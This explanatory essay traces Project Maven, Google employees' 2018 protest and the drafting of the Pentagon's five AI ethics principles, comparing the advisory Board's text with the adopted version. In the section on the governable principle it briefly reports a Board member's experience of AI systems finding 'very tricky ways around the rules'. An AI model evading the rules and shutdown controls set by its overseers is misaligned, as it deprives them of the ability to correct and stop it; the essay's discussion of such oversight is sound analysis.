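# The Pentagon's AI ethics principles and the tech workers' revolt over Project Maven

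## What did tech workers refuse to build in 2018?

Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in April 2017, uses machine learning (software that learns to recognise things from labelled examples) to identify objects in drone and other aerial footage. Google supplied some of the technology, and in 2018 thousands of its employees protested until the company agreed to let the contract lapse. Workers at other firms took up the slogan #TechWontBuildIt, refusing to build technology for the military, immigration enforcement and surveillance. The Pentagon asked an advisory board of technology executives and academics to recommend ethical principles for its use of AI. The board did so in October 2019, and the Pentagon adopted a reworded set of five in February 2020. The protesters had different aims, so whether the principles answered the protest depends on which aims are considered.

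### An aid to analysts, or a step towards targeted killing

By 2017 American drones were filming far more than anyone could watch, and nobody ever looked at most of the footage. Allen (2017), a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day and that a team working round the clock could get through only a fraction of it. Much of the analysts' work was tedious, such as counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

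Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Maven to automate some of this. His founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), ordered algorithms that would detect and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts to them, in support of the campaign against Islamic State. Col. Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who led the team, described the plan at a conference that summer. He wanted the software to recognise 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. To train the software, people first had to label more than 150,000 images by hand. Analysts began using the first algorithms on real drone missions in early December 2017, just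 over six months after the project started. Allen put the cost at about $70 million.

Google's part became public in March 2018. Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, reported on the technology site Gizmodo that employees had learned of the work from an internal mailing list and that some were outraged. A Google spokesperson said the company was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning library, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

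This made the contract sound like little more than free software, but it probably involved more. EFF, a digital rights group, took the employees' letter to imply that Google had also provided expertise and engineering staff. ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, from a group of academics who campaign for limits on military robots, likewise described Google as supplying engineering. BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test* linked the work to a contract involving Google's cloud unit, which was trying to win government business from Amazon and Microsoft. The distinction between software and staff matters because anyone can download TensorFlow, so if Google left, the Pentagon would lose the engineers but could still use the library.

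Officials and employees described the project's purpose very differently. Cukor had said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon" and would complement the human operator. Sources familiar with the partly classified programme later told the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, that the algorithms tagged objects and helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets, but did not choose targets or order strikes. A former Google employee told the newsroom that colleagues heard "drones", thought of automatic target recognition, and were soon talking about "enabling targeted killing".

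Both accounts could be true of the same software. Work promised "actionable intelligence" in his memo, and one way a military can act on intelligence is to strike. Conger and Cameron reported that Maven let the department track individuals as they came and went from different places. Even Allen, who called the project's success "frankly incredible", pointed out that the stakes are low when AI only counts cars, but that drone footage can also be used to determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. Employees could therefore object that their work might help a person decide whom to kill, even if they did not believe a machine would fire the weapon.

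The Pentagon already had a policy on machines and the use of force, but it dealt with a different worry. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. People often take this to mean that a human must control, or be able to veto, every attack. The directive contains no such requirement. It does not define "appropriate", and its definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that, once activated, select and engage targets with no further human input. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding, apart from a few exempt uses such as defending a base against a sudden attack. (The requirement about human judgment reappears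 in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version.)

Under the directive, a weapon that only points out potential targets for a human to choose from counts as semi-autonomous and does not need the senior officials' approval. So even if the military had connected Maven's output directly to an armed drone, the directive would not have required that approval as long as a person chose the targets.

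### The revolt at Google

In early April 2018, Google employees addressed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter, which IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018) reproduced, began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories demanded that Google cancel Project Maven and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

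In the letter, the employees also anticipated the defence that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work. They wrote that Google's history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart. The contract would put Google in the company of Palantir and Raytheon, they wrote, as Common Dreams (2018) reported, and helping the government with surveillance that had "potentially lethal outcomes" was unacceptable. Google's assurance about non-offensive uses did not satisfy them. The Nation's *How Tech Workers Are Fighting Back Against Collusion With ICE* quoted their answer that once Google had delivered the technology, the military could easily use it for other tasks, and that the company could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for that to third parties.

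The employees' letter opposing Project Maven had more than 3,100 signatures in April, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, and more than 4,000 by 16 May, according to Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018). Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, defended the project to staff and later helped host debates with speakers on both sides. Management promised an update on its ethics policy within a few weeks, but employees had not seen one by mid-May.

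Some Google employees resigned over Maven. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) gives the best-sourced figure, about a dozen. Its reporters spoke to several of the people leaving and heard from multiple sources about an internal document in which many of them had explained their decisions. The Associated Press (2018) reported only "several" departures. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "dozens" but gave no source, and no other account comes near that number. Besides objecting to Maven, departing employees told Gizmodo that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in objections. Some also mentioned Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its trouble with diversity.

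In May 2018, more than 90 academics joined the protest by signing ICRAC's letter, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. They called on Google to end its work on Maven and to support an international treaty against autonomous weapons. These demands went further than the employees' had.

On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current 18-month one ran out in 2019. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) described this as an attempt to head off a rebellion. Greene reportedly gave commercial reasons. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) relayed Gizmodo's account of the meeting, in which she said that the backlash had been "terrible for the company" and that Google had taken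 on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but it promised only not to renew it, so the work could continue until the contract ended.

Google's answer to their second demand came on 7 June, when Pichai published a set of AI principles. Seven of them are general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. Google then listed four kinds of technology that it would not pursue:

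- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although where there was a material risk of harm Google would still go ahead if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- anything built for a purpose that goes against widely accepted principles of human rights or international law

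Google said it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

Google's principles fell well short of a promise never to build warfare technology. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) described the list as one firm refusal, on AI made specifically for weapons, and several softer ones that could shift with the interpretation of international norms. It used Maven as an example. The rule on surveillance would probably exclude the long-term surveillance used for targeted killings in Afghanistan, but might allow the same software to be used over Iraq in the fight against Islamic State. Google could therefore arguably have signed the Maven contract again under its new principles. The employees had also asked for a policy that the company would enforce.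 Google called its principles "concrete standards", but set out no procedure for enforcing them and gave staff no role in applying them. Years later, TechRadar's *Human lives are already being lost* reported that the company was again negotiating a Pentagon contract, over the protests of more than 600 employees.

Google's withdrawal alarmed the Pentagon but did not stop Maven. Current and former officials told the Center for Public Integrity that more than a dozen large defence firms had offered to take over the work. On 27 June the deputy secretary of defense ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office to coordinate military AI. Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported that the JAIC would also take charge of Maven. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who had directed Maven, went on to lead the JAIC.

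The idea of a central AI office came from the Defense Innovation Board, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. The Board is an independent committee of technology executives and academics that advises the secretary of defense. Former secretary Ash Carter created it in 2016 to bring the Pentagon closer to Silicon Valley, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. The Pentagon later asked the Board for ethical principles. Conger and Cameron found in the minutes of a 2017 meeting that Board members had played an "advisory role" on Project Maven.

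### The spread of #TechWontBuildIt

In April, before Google gave in, the Tech Workers Coalition, a Silicon Valley labour group, launched a public petition asking Google to drop Maven and asking Microsoft, IBM and Amazon to stay out of defence contracts too. The coalition objected that companies holding sensitive data on users around the world should not build "offensive technology for one country's military". Eaves (2018), in *Tech workers revolt*, counted only 199 signatures on 30 April, and C4ISRNET found only 300 in late July. The protests that had influence came from employees who objected to specific contracts at their own companies.

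Most of the contracts that tech workers opposed in 2018 did not involve the Pentagon. In June, when the Trump administration was separating migrant children from their parents, Microsoft employees asked the company to stop working for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). By their account, Microsoft had a $19.4 million contract to supply the agency with data processing and AI. The company replied that it did not work directly with ICE on enforcement operations. The employees objected to any link with the agency and wrote, "we refuse to be complicit". They also wanted Microsoft to drop any other client that supported ICE, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In tech worker dissent, signs of a broader shift*.

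Amazon employees demanded that the company stop marketing face-recognition software to police departments. Workers at Salesforce, which sells cloud software to businesses, protested against a contract with an immigration agency. The Monitor names the agency as ICE, but *Issue 10*, a late-July newsletter from the Tech Workers Coalition, which was closer to the campaign, names Customs and Border Protection. The newsletter also reported that Microsoft workers and activists had just delivered more than 300,000 signatures against Microsoft's contract with ICE, and presented this as proof of how far "the #techwontbuildit movement" had grown. Most of the signatures must have come from the general public.

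Much of what workers meant by #TechWontBuildIt was outside the Pentagon's authority. ICE and Customs and Border Protection belong to the Department of Homeland Security, and police departments answer to cities and states, so principles that the Department of Defense wrote for itself would not bind any of them.

### What the workers wanted

The campaigns combined several demands, often in the same letter, and an employer or government could meet some without meeting the others.

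Many workers wanted their companies to do no military work at all. The Google letter comes close to this position, since "warfare technology" would cover nearly anything built for combat, and some of the employees who resigned said Google should not be involved in military work. Engineering students at Stanford pledged not to interview with Google until it had a firm policy against military projects. No rules about how the armed forces use AI could satisfy people who object to working for the military at all.

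Others objected to **particular uses**: drone strikes, the deportation of migrants, face recognition by police, or weapons that select their own targets. A written rule banning one of these uses would remove the objection to it, but a promise to carry it out more carefully might not. The argument over Maven had already shown that uses are hard to separate, because the same image-sorting tool can be used for different purposes.

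Workers also wanted **a say over what they built**. One employee who resigned from Google complained to Gizmodo about how the company had handled people's concerns. The Tech Workers Coalition asked for independent oversight and "binding ethical standards", and the Stanford students told The Nation that they wanted "to determine what our role is" in the future that AI would bring. The demand continued beyond Maven when Google employees protested in August 2018 against a censored search engine the company was developing for China. In *Dear Google Employees*, Rushkoff (2018) praised them for insisting on knowing what they were building. They had some leverage because people with their skills were hard to replace.

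The Pentagon could not give Google's engineers a vote on Google's contracts, so it was mainly up to employers to meet the demand for a say. But the Pentagon could have told the engineers more about what their work was for. When Conger and Cameron asked about Google's role in March 2018, a Defense Department spokesperson replied that Project Maven did not discuss the details of its contracts, including the names of its contractors.

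## Were the principles meant to win back Silicon Valley?

One purpose of the principles was to win back the technology industry. Officials more or less said so, and they asked for the principles less than six weeks after Google announced that it would let the Maven contract lapse. The principles also had other purposes, some of which might have led the Pentagon to write similar rules even if nobody at Google had protested.

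### What officials said

On 28 June 2018 roughly 50 defence officials received an internal memo. "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," it said, warning that the United States would not compete effectively unless the department won the "hearts and minds" of its "key supporters". The Center for Public Integrity, which reported on the memo, took it as a sign that the Pentagon feared alienating the experts it needed for military AI.

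The request for principles became public two weeks later, on 11 July, when Brendan McCord told a meeting of the Board in Mountain View, California, that the department wanted its help in developing "AI principles for defense". McCord was head of machine learning at the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, and later told the podcast Eye on AI that he had helped manage Google's part of Maven. At the meeting, he listed ethics, humanitarian considerations and AI safety as concerns. The link to the protests came from C4ISRNET's reporter, whose article *For DIUx the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018) described the military as following Google and IBM, which had published principles to reassure their employees and the public.

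Joshua Marcuse, the Board's executive director, managed the review and spoke more directly about its audience. Around the end of 2018 he told the Center for Public Integrity that outside experts "have to choose to work with us", so the Pentagon had to offer them "a meaningful, verifiable commitment" that would let them feel "confident that they're the good guys". He called the critics' concerns legitimate, since the department has legal authority to wage war and, in some circumstances, to invade people's privacy. He made a similar point in Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* in January 2019, saying that caution and rigorous testing would "address a lot of the concerns" of the department's partners and potential partners.

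Marcuse did not offer to keep AI out of weapons. "We're not going to sit on the sidelines," he told the Center, and he did not expect the Board to try to change Directive 3000.09. The Center reported that the Trump administration had been discussing how to make it clearer to the military's own engineers that the directive did not ban autonomy in weapons. The quarrel over Maven interrupted that discussion, and the department's leaders decided to seek the Board's support first. If this is right, they hoped the Board would help them both find people to build AI and put it into weapons.

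Shanahan, the former head of Maven, later described the break with Google largely as a failure of communication. In November 2019, days after the Board approved its text, he appeared at a conference with Schmidt and Kent Walker, a senior vice president at Google. "We lost the narrative very quickly," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon*. He thought the biggest lesson might be that each side needed to be open about what it was trying to achieve. He also said the government had been willing to talk about Maven but Google had been reluctant. His claim about the government is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's refusal in March 2018 to name the project's contractors.

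When the Pentagon adopted its principles in February 2020, Shanahan himself connected them with Google. He told reporters that if the department had had them when it launched Maven, and had been transparent about its aims, "maybe we would have had a different outcome", according to AFP's *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use* (2020). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military adopts new ethics principles for using AI in war* reported that he thought the principles were helping to regain the industry's support. Shanahan evidently believed that principles could have helped to prevent the break, but in these remarks neither he nor Marcuse said that the break was why the department had asked for them.

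Defense One called the effort behind the principles "in part" a response to Maven, and AFP described them as a measure "aimed at convincing US tech giants to collaborate with the military". Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) gave a broader aim of reassuring the public, including potential partners in Silicon Valley.

The official publications reveal less. Neither the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) nor the main report of the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* mentions Google or Maven. In a supporting document that explained its reasoning more fully, the Board gave four reasons for acting now, including the chance to work more closely with universities and companies. But it wrote that these ties had been weakening for thirty years, and did not mention Maven in explaining why.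 Its account of the consultation mentions Google only as the employer of some of the people the Board consulted.

### The Pentagon's other reasons

Marcuse told Defense One that the demand for principles had come from within the department, particularly from Dana Deasy, its chief information officer. James Mattis, then secretary of defense, had given his "full and enthusiastic" support. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not software that analyses data or helps people make decisions, and Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, told Defense One that the Pentagon had no policy for this wider range of uses. Marcuse expected the armed services to draw on the principles when they wrote training manuals and planned operations.

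The department had also made ethics part of its AI strategy, which it sent to Congress in June 2018. A spokesperson told C4ISRNET that the strategy emphasised a commitment "to lead in military ethics and AI safety". But Google employees had sent their letter two months earlier, and the strategy also stressed partnerships with industry, so it does not show that the interest in ethics was independent of the protest. The defence authorisation act for 2019 requires the official in charge of coordinating military AI to help develop ethical policies for it. The Board described its work as support for that mandate, but the act became law in August 2018, a month after the Pentagon had asked for the principles.

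The principles were also meant for other governments. Officials from partner countries joined an informal working group that helped the Board, which hoped its principles would help shape international norms. In February 2020 Shanahan said he had found much common ground with European allies, in "stark contrast to Russia and China", according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. He had earlier pointed out that neither rival had spent 15 months holding public hearings on the ethics of military AI. He also told reporters that the nation that successfully put AI principles into practice would lead in AI for many years.

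Officials used the same contrast to appeal to engineers. At a conference after Google's withdrawal, Marcuse urged them to look beyond how the military would use any one weapon. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that he wanted them to ask how countries that value democracy and civil liberty would use AI to compete with those that do not.

There is therefore a strong case that the principles were partly a response to the protest. The request followed soon after Google's announcement and the "hearts and minds" memo, and the man who ran the review said that it had to persuade reluctant experts. But companies were already publishing AI principles, and the Pentagon needed rules for software that its weapons policy did not cover, so it would probably have written some eventually. The protest better explains why it asked when it did and why it consulted outsiders so extensively.

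### Whom the Board consulted

In October 2018 Marcuse promised that the Board would hear from "AI skeptics, department critics" and leading engineers who had never worked with the Pentagon, according to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board to Explore the Ethics of AI in War* (2018). The Board then held closed roundtables at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford in early 2019. It had planned a public listening session alongside each, but cancelled the one at Harvard because a government shutdown kept it from publishing the legally required notice.

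The Board consulted more than 100 experts inside and outside the department and received almost 200 pages of public comments. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials "cross-examined" a draft, and the Board used their comments to refine its recommendations so that they would not compromise "mission effectiveness". In a classified session, participants tested the principles against current intelligence about possible uses of AI in war. The Board approved its text unanimously on 31 October 2019.

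The technology industry was well represented. The roundtable participants included Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Facebook, Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, and Frank Long, an associate product manager at Google. The Board also interviewed two members of Google's policy staff, and one of its own members, Milo Medin, was a Google vice president. The Board also invited some firm critics of military AI, including Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who had signed the academics' letter supporting Google's protesters.

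There is no sign, however, that any of the protesting workers took part. The Board did not list any roundtable participant as representing a workers' group, and no such group was among the 17 people and organisations whose written submissions make up the Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019). One submission came from an employee of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and several came from staff at defence contractors such as Raytheon and Booz Allen. The closest link to the protesters may be Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over Maven. Internet Health Report (2022) described her as a volunteer with Kosmyna's campaign, but the Board did not name her as a roundtable participant. Several participants asked the Board to withhold their names, so a protester could have attended without the public knowing.

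At the public session at Stanford in April 2019, Pentagon lawyer Charles Allen defended Maven. He said that software like Maven's could help commanders avoid harming civilians, and that the JAIC had adapted it to help first responders in wildfires and hurricanes. About two dozen members of the public then spoke, for up to five minutes each, according to VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics*.

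Some of them challenged the idea that better technology would make war more humane. Suchman asked the Board to distinguish hitting a target precisely from correctly identifying a person as a lawful target, C4ISRNET (2019) reported. This distinction applied to Maven too. Kosmyna argued that autonomous weapons would make it unclear whether the programmer, the commander or the machine was accountable for an attack, and that semi-autonomous weapons could offer the same gains in accuracy.

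Of the speakers, Amanda Askell, a researcher at OpenAI, came closest to describing the workers' unease. She saw "a fairly large intellectual divide" between AI researchers and defence experts. She said many researchers did not fully understand the Pentagon's motives and were uncomfortable with the idea that it might use their work in harmful ways. She thought defence experts might not understand the researchers any better.

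The public had one more chance to speak, at the meeting where the Board voted. Each person had two minutes, and Board members were not allowed to reply. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record questions about China, military contracts, veterans' mental health and racial bias in face recognition, but none about Maven or tech workers' objections.

### Executives, employees or recruits?

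Marcuse and Shanahan seem to have been thinking mainly of programmers, and less of technology executives. Many executives already wanted the Pentagon's business. A former Google employee told the Center for Public Integrity that the industry was divided between people who answered to shareholders and wanted defence contracts, and "the rank and file who have to build the things". Executives still stood to gain from the principles, which they could cite when employees objected. Defense One reported that officials hoped publishing the principles would let willing companies work with the Pentagon without sending mixed messages to the public and their own staff.

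Marcuse appealed to the objectors at the conference that MeriTalk covered, saying that the engineers "taking issue with our approach should be active participants" in making military AI ethical and safe. Shanahan was a little less sympathetic. In February 2020 he acknowledged that some people had "serious concerns about working with the Department of Defense", but said he sometimes thought the angst was "a little hyped".

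Officials also worried about recruitment. Ferdinando reports in *‘Exciting, Crucial’ Time in Artificial Intelligence Development* that at the meeting where he announced the request to the Board, McCord named attracting "world-class talent" as one of the themes of the new JAIC. Chris Lynch, who recruited technologists to spend a few years working on Pentagon problems, told the Center for Public Integrity that if the best engineers stayed away, the department would go ahead with less capable people, whose mistakes might put soldiers in danger.

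This was an appeal to engineers who might work for the military if they trusted it, and it offered little to those who rejected military work altogether. In these statements, officials talked about Google, Maven and Silicon Valley, but none mentioned #TechWontBuildIt or the immigration and police contracts that many of its supporters were protesting.

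## What do the principles say, and what did critics object to?

The Board recommended that the Pentagon's use of AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department kept all five headings when it adopted the principles in February 2020, but reworded the text under each. The principles cover AI used in combat and for all other purposes, such as predicting when an aircraft will need repairs. They set conditions on how the department builds and uses AI, but do not rule out any use.

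### The two texts compared

The table lists the main differences between the text the Defense Innovation Board recommended and the text in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Principle | The Board's text (October 2019) | The adopted text (February 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Human beings "should" exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for AI's development, deployment, use "and outcomes" | Department personnel "will" exercise appropriate judgment "and care" and remain responsible for AI's development, deployment and use |
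| Equitable | Deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Deliberate steps to "minimize" unintended bias |
| Traceable | AI engineering advanced enough for "technical experts" to understand the technology, with auditable methods and data sources | AI developed and deployed so that "relevant personnel" understand it, with auditable methods and data sources |
| Reliable | A well-defined "domain of use", with tests of safety, security and "robustness" throughout a system's life | Well-defined "uses", with tests of safety, security and "effectiveness" throughout a system's life |
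| Governable | Ability to avoid "unintended harm or disruption", and "human or automated" shutdown of systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to avoid "unintended consequences", and to shut down systems that show "unintended behavior" |

According to Navy Times, Shanahan, the head of the JAIC, said lawyers had made most of the changes so that the language would suit the department. He said the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's recommendations.

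The change from "should" to "will" strengthened all five principles. The Board had asked the department only to "set the goal" of meeting them, whereas the adopted text commits the department to them. Schmidt, the Board's chair, said of the Board's text, "This is our proposal to them, this is not their policy," according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology.

Dropping the word "outcomes" from the adopted text was probably the most serious loss. The Defense Innovation Board regarded AI systems as tools with no legal or moral standing, so people had to answer for what the systems did. Its supporting document spread this responsibility across the officials who design, buy and test a system, the commanders and operators who use it in combat, and the United States itself, which is answerable under international law for its forces' wrongful acts. CNAS's *Preparing the Military for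 a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) called responsibility for outcomes the most important part of the principle. Without it, someone who had developed and used a system with due care could more easily disown a bad result. The adopted text also replaced "human beings" with the department's own personnel, so it no longer clearly covers the contractors who build many of the department's systems.

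The adopted text weakened the equitable principle by changing "avoid" bias to "minimize" bias, but it also widened the principle to cover any unintended bias. The Board had been concerned only with bias that would harm people. The Board expected the principle to matter more outside combat. Software that recommended people for promotion, for example, might repeat the bias in old personnel records.

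Shanahan said the department had gone further than the Board on the traceable principle, because "relevant personnel" is a broader group than "technical experts". It could include a commander or an intelligence analyst, although the department decides who is relevant. The reliable principle changed least. Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" was a small loss, since robustness usually means that a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions, while effectiveness means that it does its job.

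The Board itself argued over the governable principle, which covers shutting systems down. A draft on the morning of the vote required an ability to "disengage or deactivate" misbehaving systems, without specifying who or what would do it. Breaking Defense reported that one member, Danny Hillis, "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Hillis had tried to govern such systems and had seen them find "very tricky ways around the rules", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, where the Board met. The Board added the phrase "human or automated". Milo Medin, the Google vice president on the Board, said the automated part need not be AI and could be simple software or a physical cut-out, like the gear that stopped early fighter planes from shooting off their own propellers.

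Even the amended text did not guarantee that a person could stop the machine, because an automated switch alone would satisfy it. The Board explained in a footnote that it had not demanded more because the military already has weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point, and a higher standard for AI "could constrain the Department". When the department removed "human or automated", it largely restored the draft wording that Hillis had wanted to change.

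It also removed "escalatory", the principles' only reference to the danger that AI might widen a conflict. "Unintended behavior" still covers escalation, so the text mainly lost emphasis. But in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, written for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2019) said this principle particularly concerned arms-control advocates because it affects whether commanders can prevent unintended escalation, above all in a nuclear crisis.

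### Project Maven under the five principles

If the principles the Pentagon adopted had existed in 2017, the Project Maven team would have had to do more work before analysts could use its software.

Analysts already reviewed what the software flagged, so the "responsible" principle would have mattered most to the commanders who acted on the results. In the Board's view, commanders can answer for a system only if they have the right training and know how it behaves. For example, a commander who ordered a strike after the software flagged a truck would need to know how often it mislabelled trucks, and could not blame the software for a mistake.

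The equitable principle would have required the team to look for patterns in the software's errors. Software trained on footage from one region might mistake ordinary vehicles in another for military ones, and civilians could die. The team could still have tuned the software to find enemy fighters, because the Board wanted some systems to be "appropriately biased" towards targeting combatants, as long as they also minimised harm to civilians.

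Traceability would have required a record of where the 150,000 training images came from and how people had labelled them. The Board also suggested logging who used a system and for what purpose, to discourage "off-label use", or use for anything other than the intended task. Google employees had a similar fear, that the military could easily turn their technology to other tasks. But the department would have owned the logs, and the principle does not require it to show them to a supplier's engineers or to the public.

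Under the reliable principle, the team would have had to define the software's job, such as recognising 38 classes of object in drone video, and test it on that job. A new job would have needed new tests. But the department writes the definition, so it could have added selecting targets for air strikes. The governable principle would have been the easiest to meet, since analysts could have switched the software off and gone back to watching the footage themselves.

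Maven could have met all five principles and still helped the military decide whom to kill. Google employees demanded in their letter that the company cancel the project and never build warfare technology, and none of the principles would have required either. At most, the principles would have made the work on Maven more careful and better documented.

### Vague wording and no forbidden uses

Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who had spoken at the Board's public session at Stanford, told a reporter, "I worry that the principles are a bit of an ethics-washing project," meaning that the Pentagon might be publishing them to improve its image without changing what it did. She objected in particular to the word "appropriate", which she said was "open to a lot of interpretations". The adopted text uses it twice, to describe the judgment people must exercise and the understanding they must have.

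According to the Los Angeles Times, Shanahan replied that the wording was broad on purpose because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain the military. "Tech adapts. Tech evolves," he said. The Board gave a fuller answer, taken from a statement by American diplomats at international talks on autonomous weapons in 2016. The diplomats argued that no "one-size-fits-all" standard could work, because the right amount of human judgment depends on what a weapon does, how its operator controls it and whether civilians are nearby.

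This explains why one rule cannot fit every system, but not why the department could not write narrower rules for particular kinds of system. The Board had suggested some. For AI that might escalate a conflict, it proposed "circuit breakers" similar to those that automatically halt stock trading when prices move too far. These could, for example, limit how much force a system may use. The Board also recommended that the JAIC classify the department's uses of AI by risk and scrutinise the riskier ones more closely. The adopted principles include none of this detail, which would have made the meaning of "appropriate" clearer.

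Other critics wanted the Pentagon to give up certain uses of AI. The Arms Control Association had asked the Board to ensure human control over all weapons, and to make autonomous weapons shut down if they lost contact with their operators. The Board's text did neither. Breaking Defense concluded that it could conceivably allow a "killer robot", provided that the people who designed and commanded the machine were accountable for what it did. The Board wrote that it had not designed the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities".

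In the Board's defence, the laws of war already prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, whether or not they use AI. Michael McQuade, the Board member who presented much of the text, said the Board had focused as much on non-combat systems as on combat ones. The Board had also heard from people who thought no military use of AI could be ethical, and no principles for using AI could have satisfied them.

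The Board's principles do not prohibit using AI to help command nuclear weapons, even though a ban might have had wide support. In August 2019, two writers associated with the US Air Force called for an AI system to help command the country's nuclear weapons, modelled on a Russian system known as the "dead hand". The Board noted that Shanahan and Robert Work, who founded Maven, had both publicly opposed deploying such a system.

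The opposite worry, that the principles might restrict the military too much, came mainly from the people who wrote them. It was the reason for both the Board's footnote about the off switch and Shanahan's defence of broad wording.

### The industry's part in writing them

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had recently left an AI ethics research group at the MIT Media Lab, attacked the principles for their origins. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), he argued that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to head off legal limits on what they could sell. The companies could accept voluntary principles, or mild laws that required technical adjustments, but not bans. He contrasted their approach with #TechWontBuildIt and with grassroots campaigns for laws forbidding some uses, such as face recognition by police.

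Ochigame saw the Board's text as part of the same effort. Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company when he was appointed to lead the Board, whose members also included executives from Microsoft and Facebook. A Pentagon employee who policed conflicts of interest lost her role with the Board after she challenged the department's closeness to Schmidt and to Jeff Bezos of Amazon. The text appeared less than a week after the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a $10 billion cloud-computing contract. In Ochigame's view, the principles encouraged the military to buy "ethical" AI from Silicon Valley and closed off questions such as whether to prohibit targeted killing by drone.

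The conflict of interest was real, since companies that sell AI to the military benefit if buying it looks ethical, but it does not explain the wording very well. The Board, which included technology executives, proposed wording that held people responsible for outcomes and mentioned human shutdown, and the Pentagon removed both. The Board also warned that suppliers may take more risks when the government shields them from liability. This warning did not favour the industry, although the Board made no recommendation about it. When Ochigame quoted the Board's wish for AI biased towards targeting combatants, he left out the second half of the sentence, about reducing harm to civilians.

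He objected more broadly that no one could enforce the principles, and he called for "legally enforceable restrictions" instead. Under the Board's recommendations, the department would have overseen itself, with a senior committee keeping AI projects consistent with the principles and the JAIC assessing whether the department was applying them.

### What the department did next

Several experts welcomed the principles, provided the department acted on them. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, called their adoption a good first step and hoped it would encourage international norms. She said the military still had to show that it could critically evaluate the huge amounts of data AI relies on and deal with the cybersecurity risks. CNAS called the Board's text a milestone but warned that it would have little effect without support from senior officers and more technical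 expertise in the department.

*Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommended that officials approach the campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons and the researchers who were discouraging colleagues from military work. Neither these critics nor the Pentagon wanted weapons that ran out of control. Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, thought the adopted principles could greatly reduce the risks "if fully implemented", which would mean training military staff and making contractors comply. Shanahan likewise called writing the principles "the easy part".

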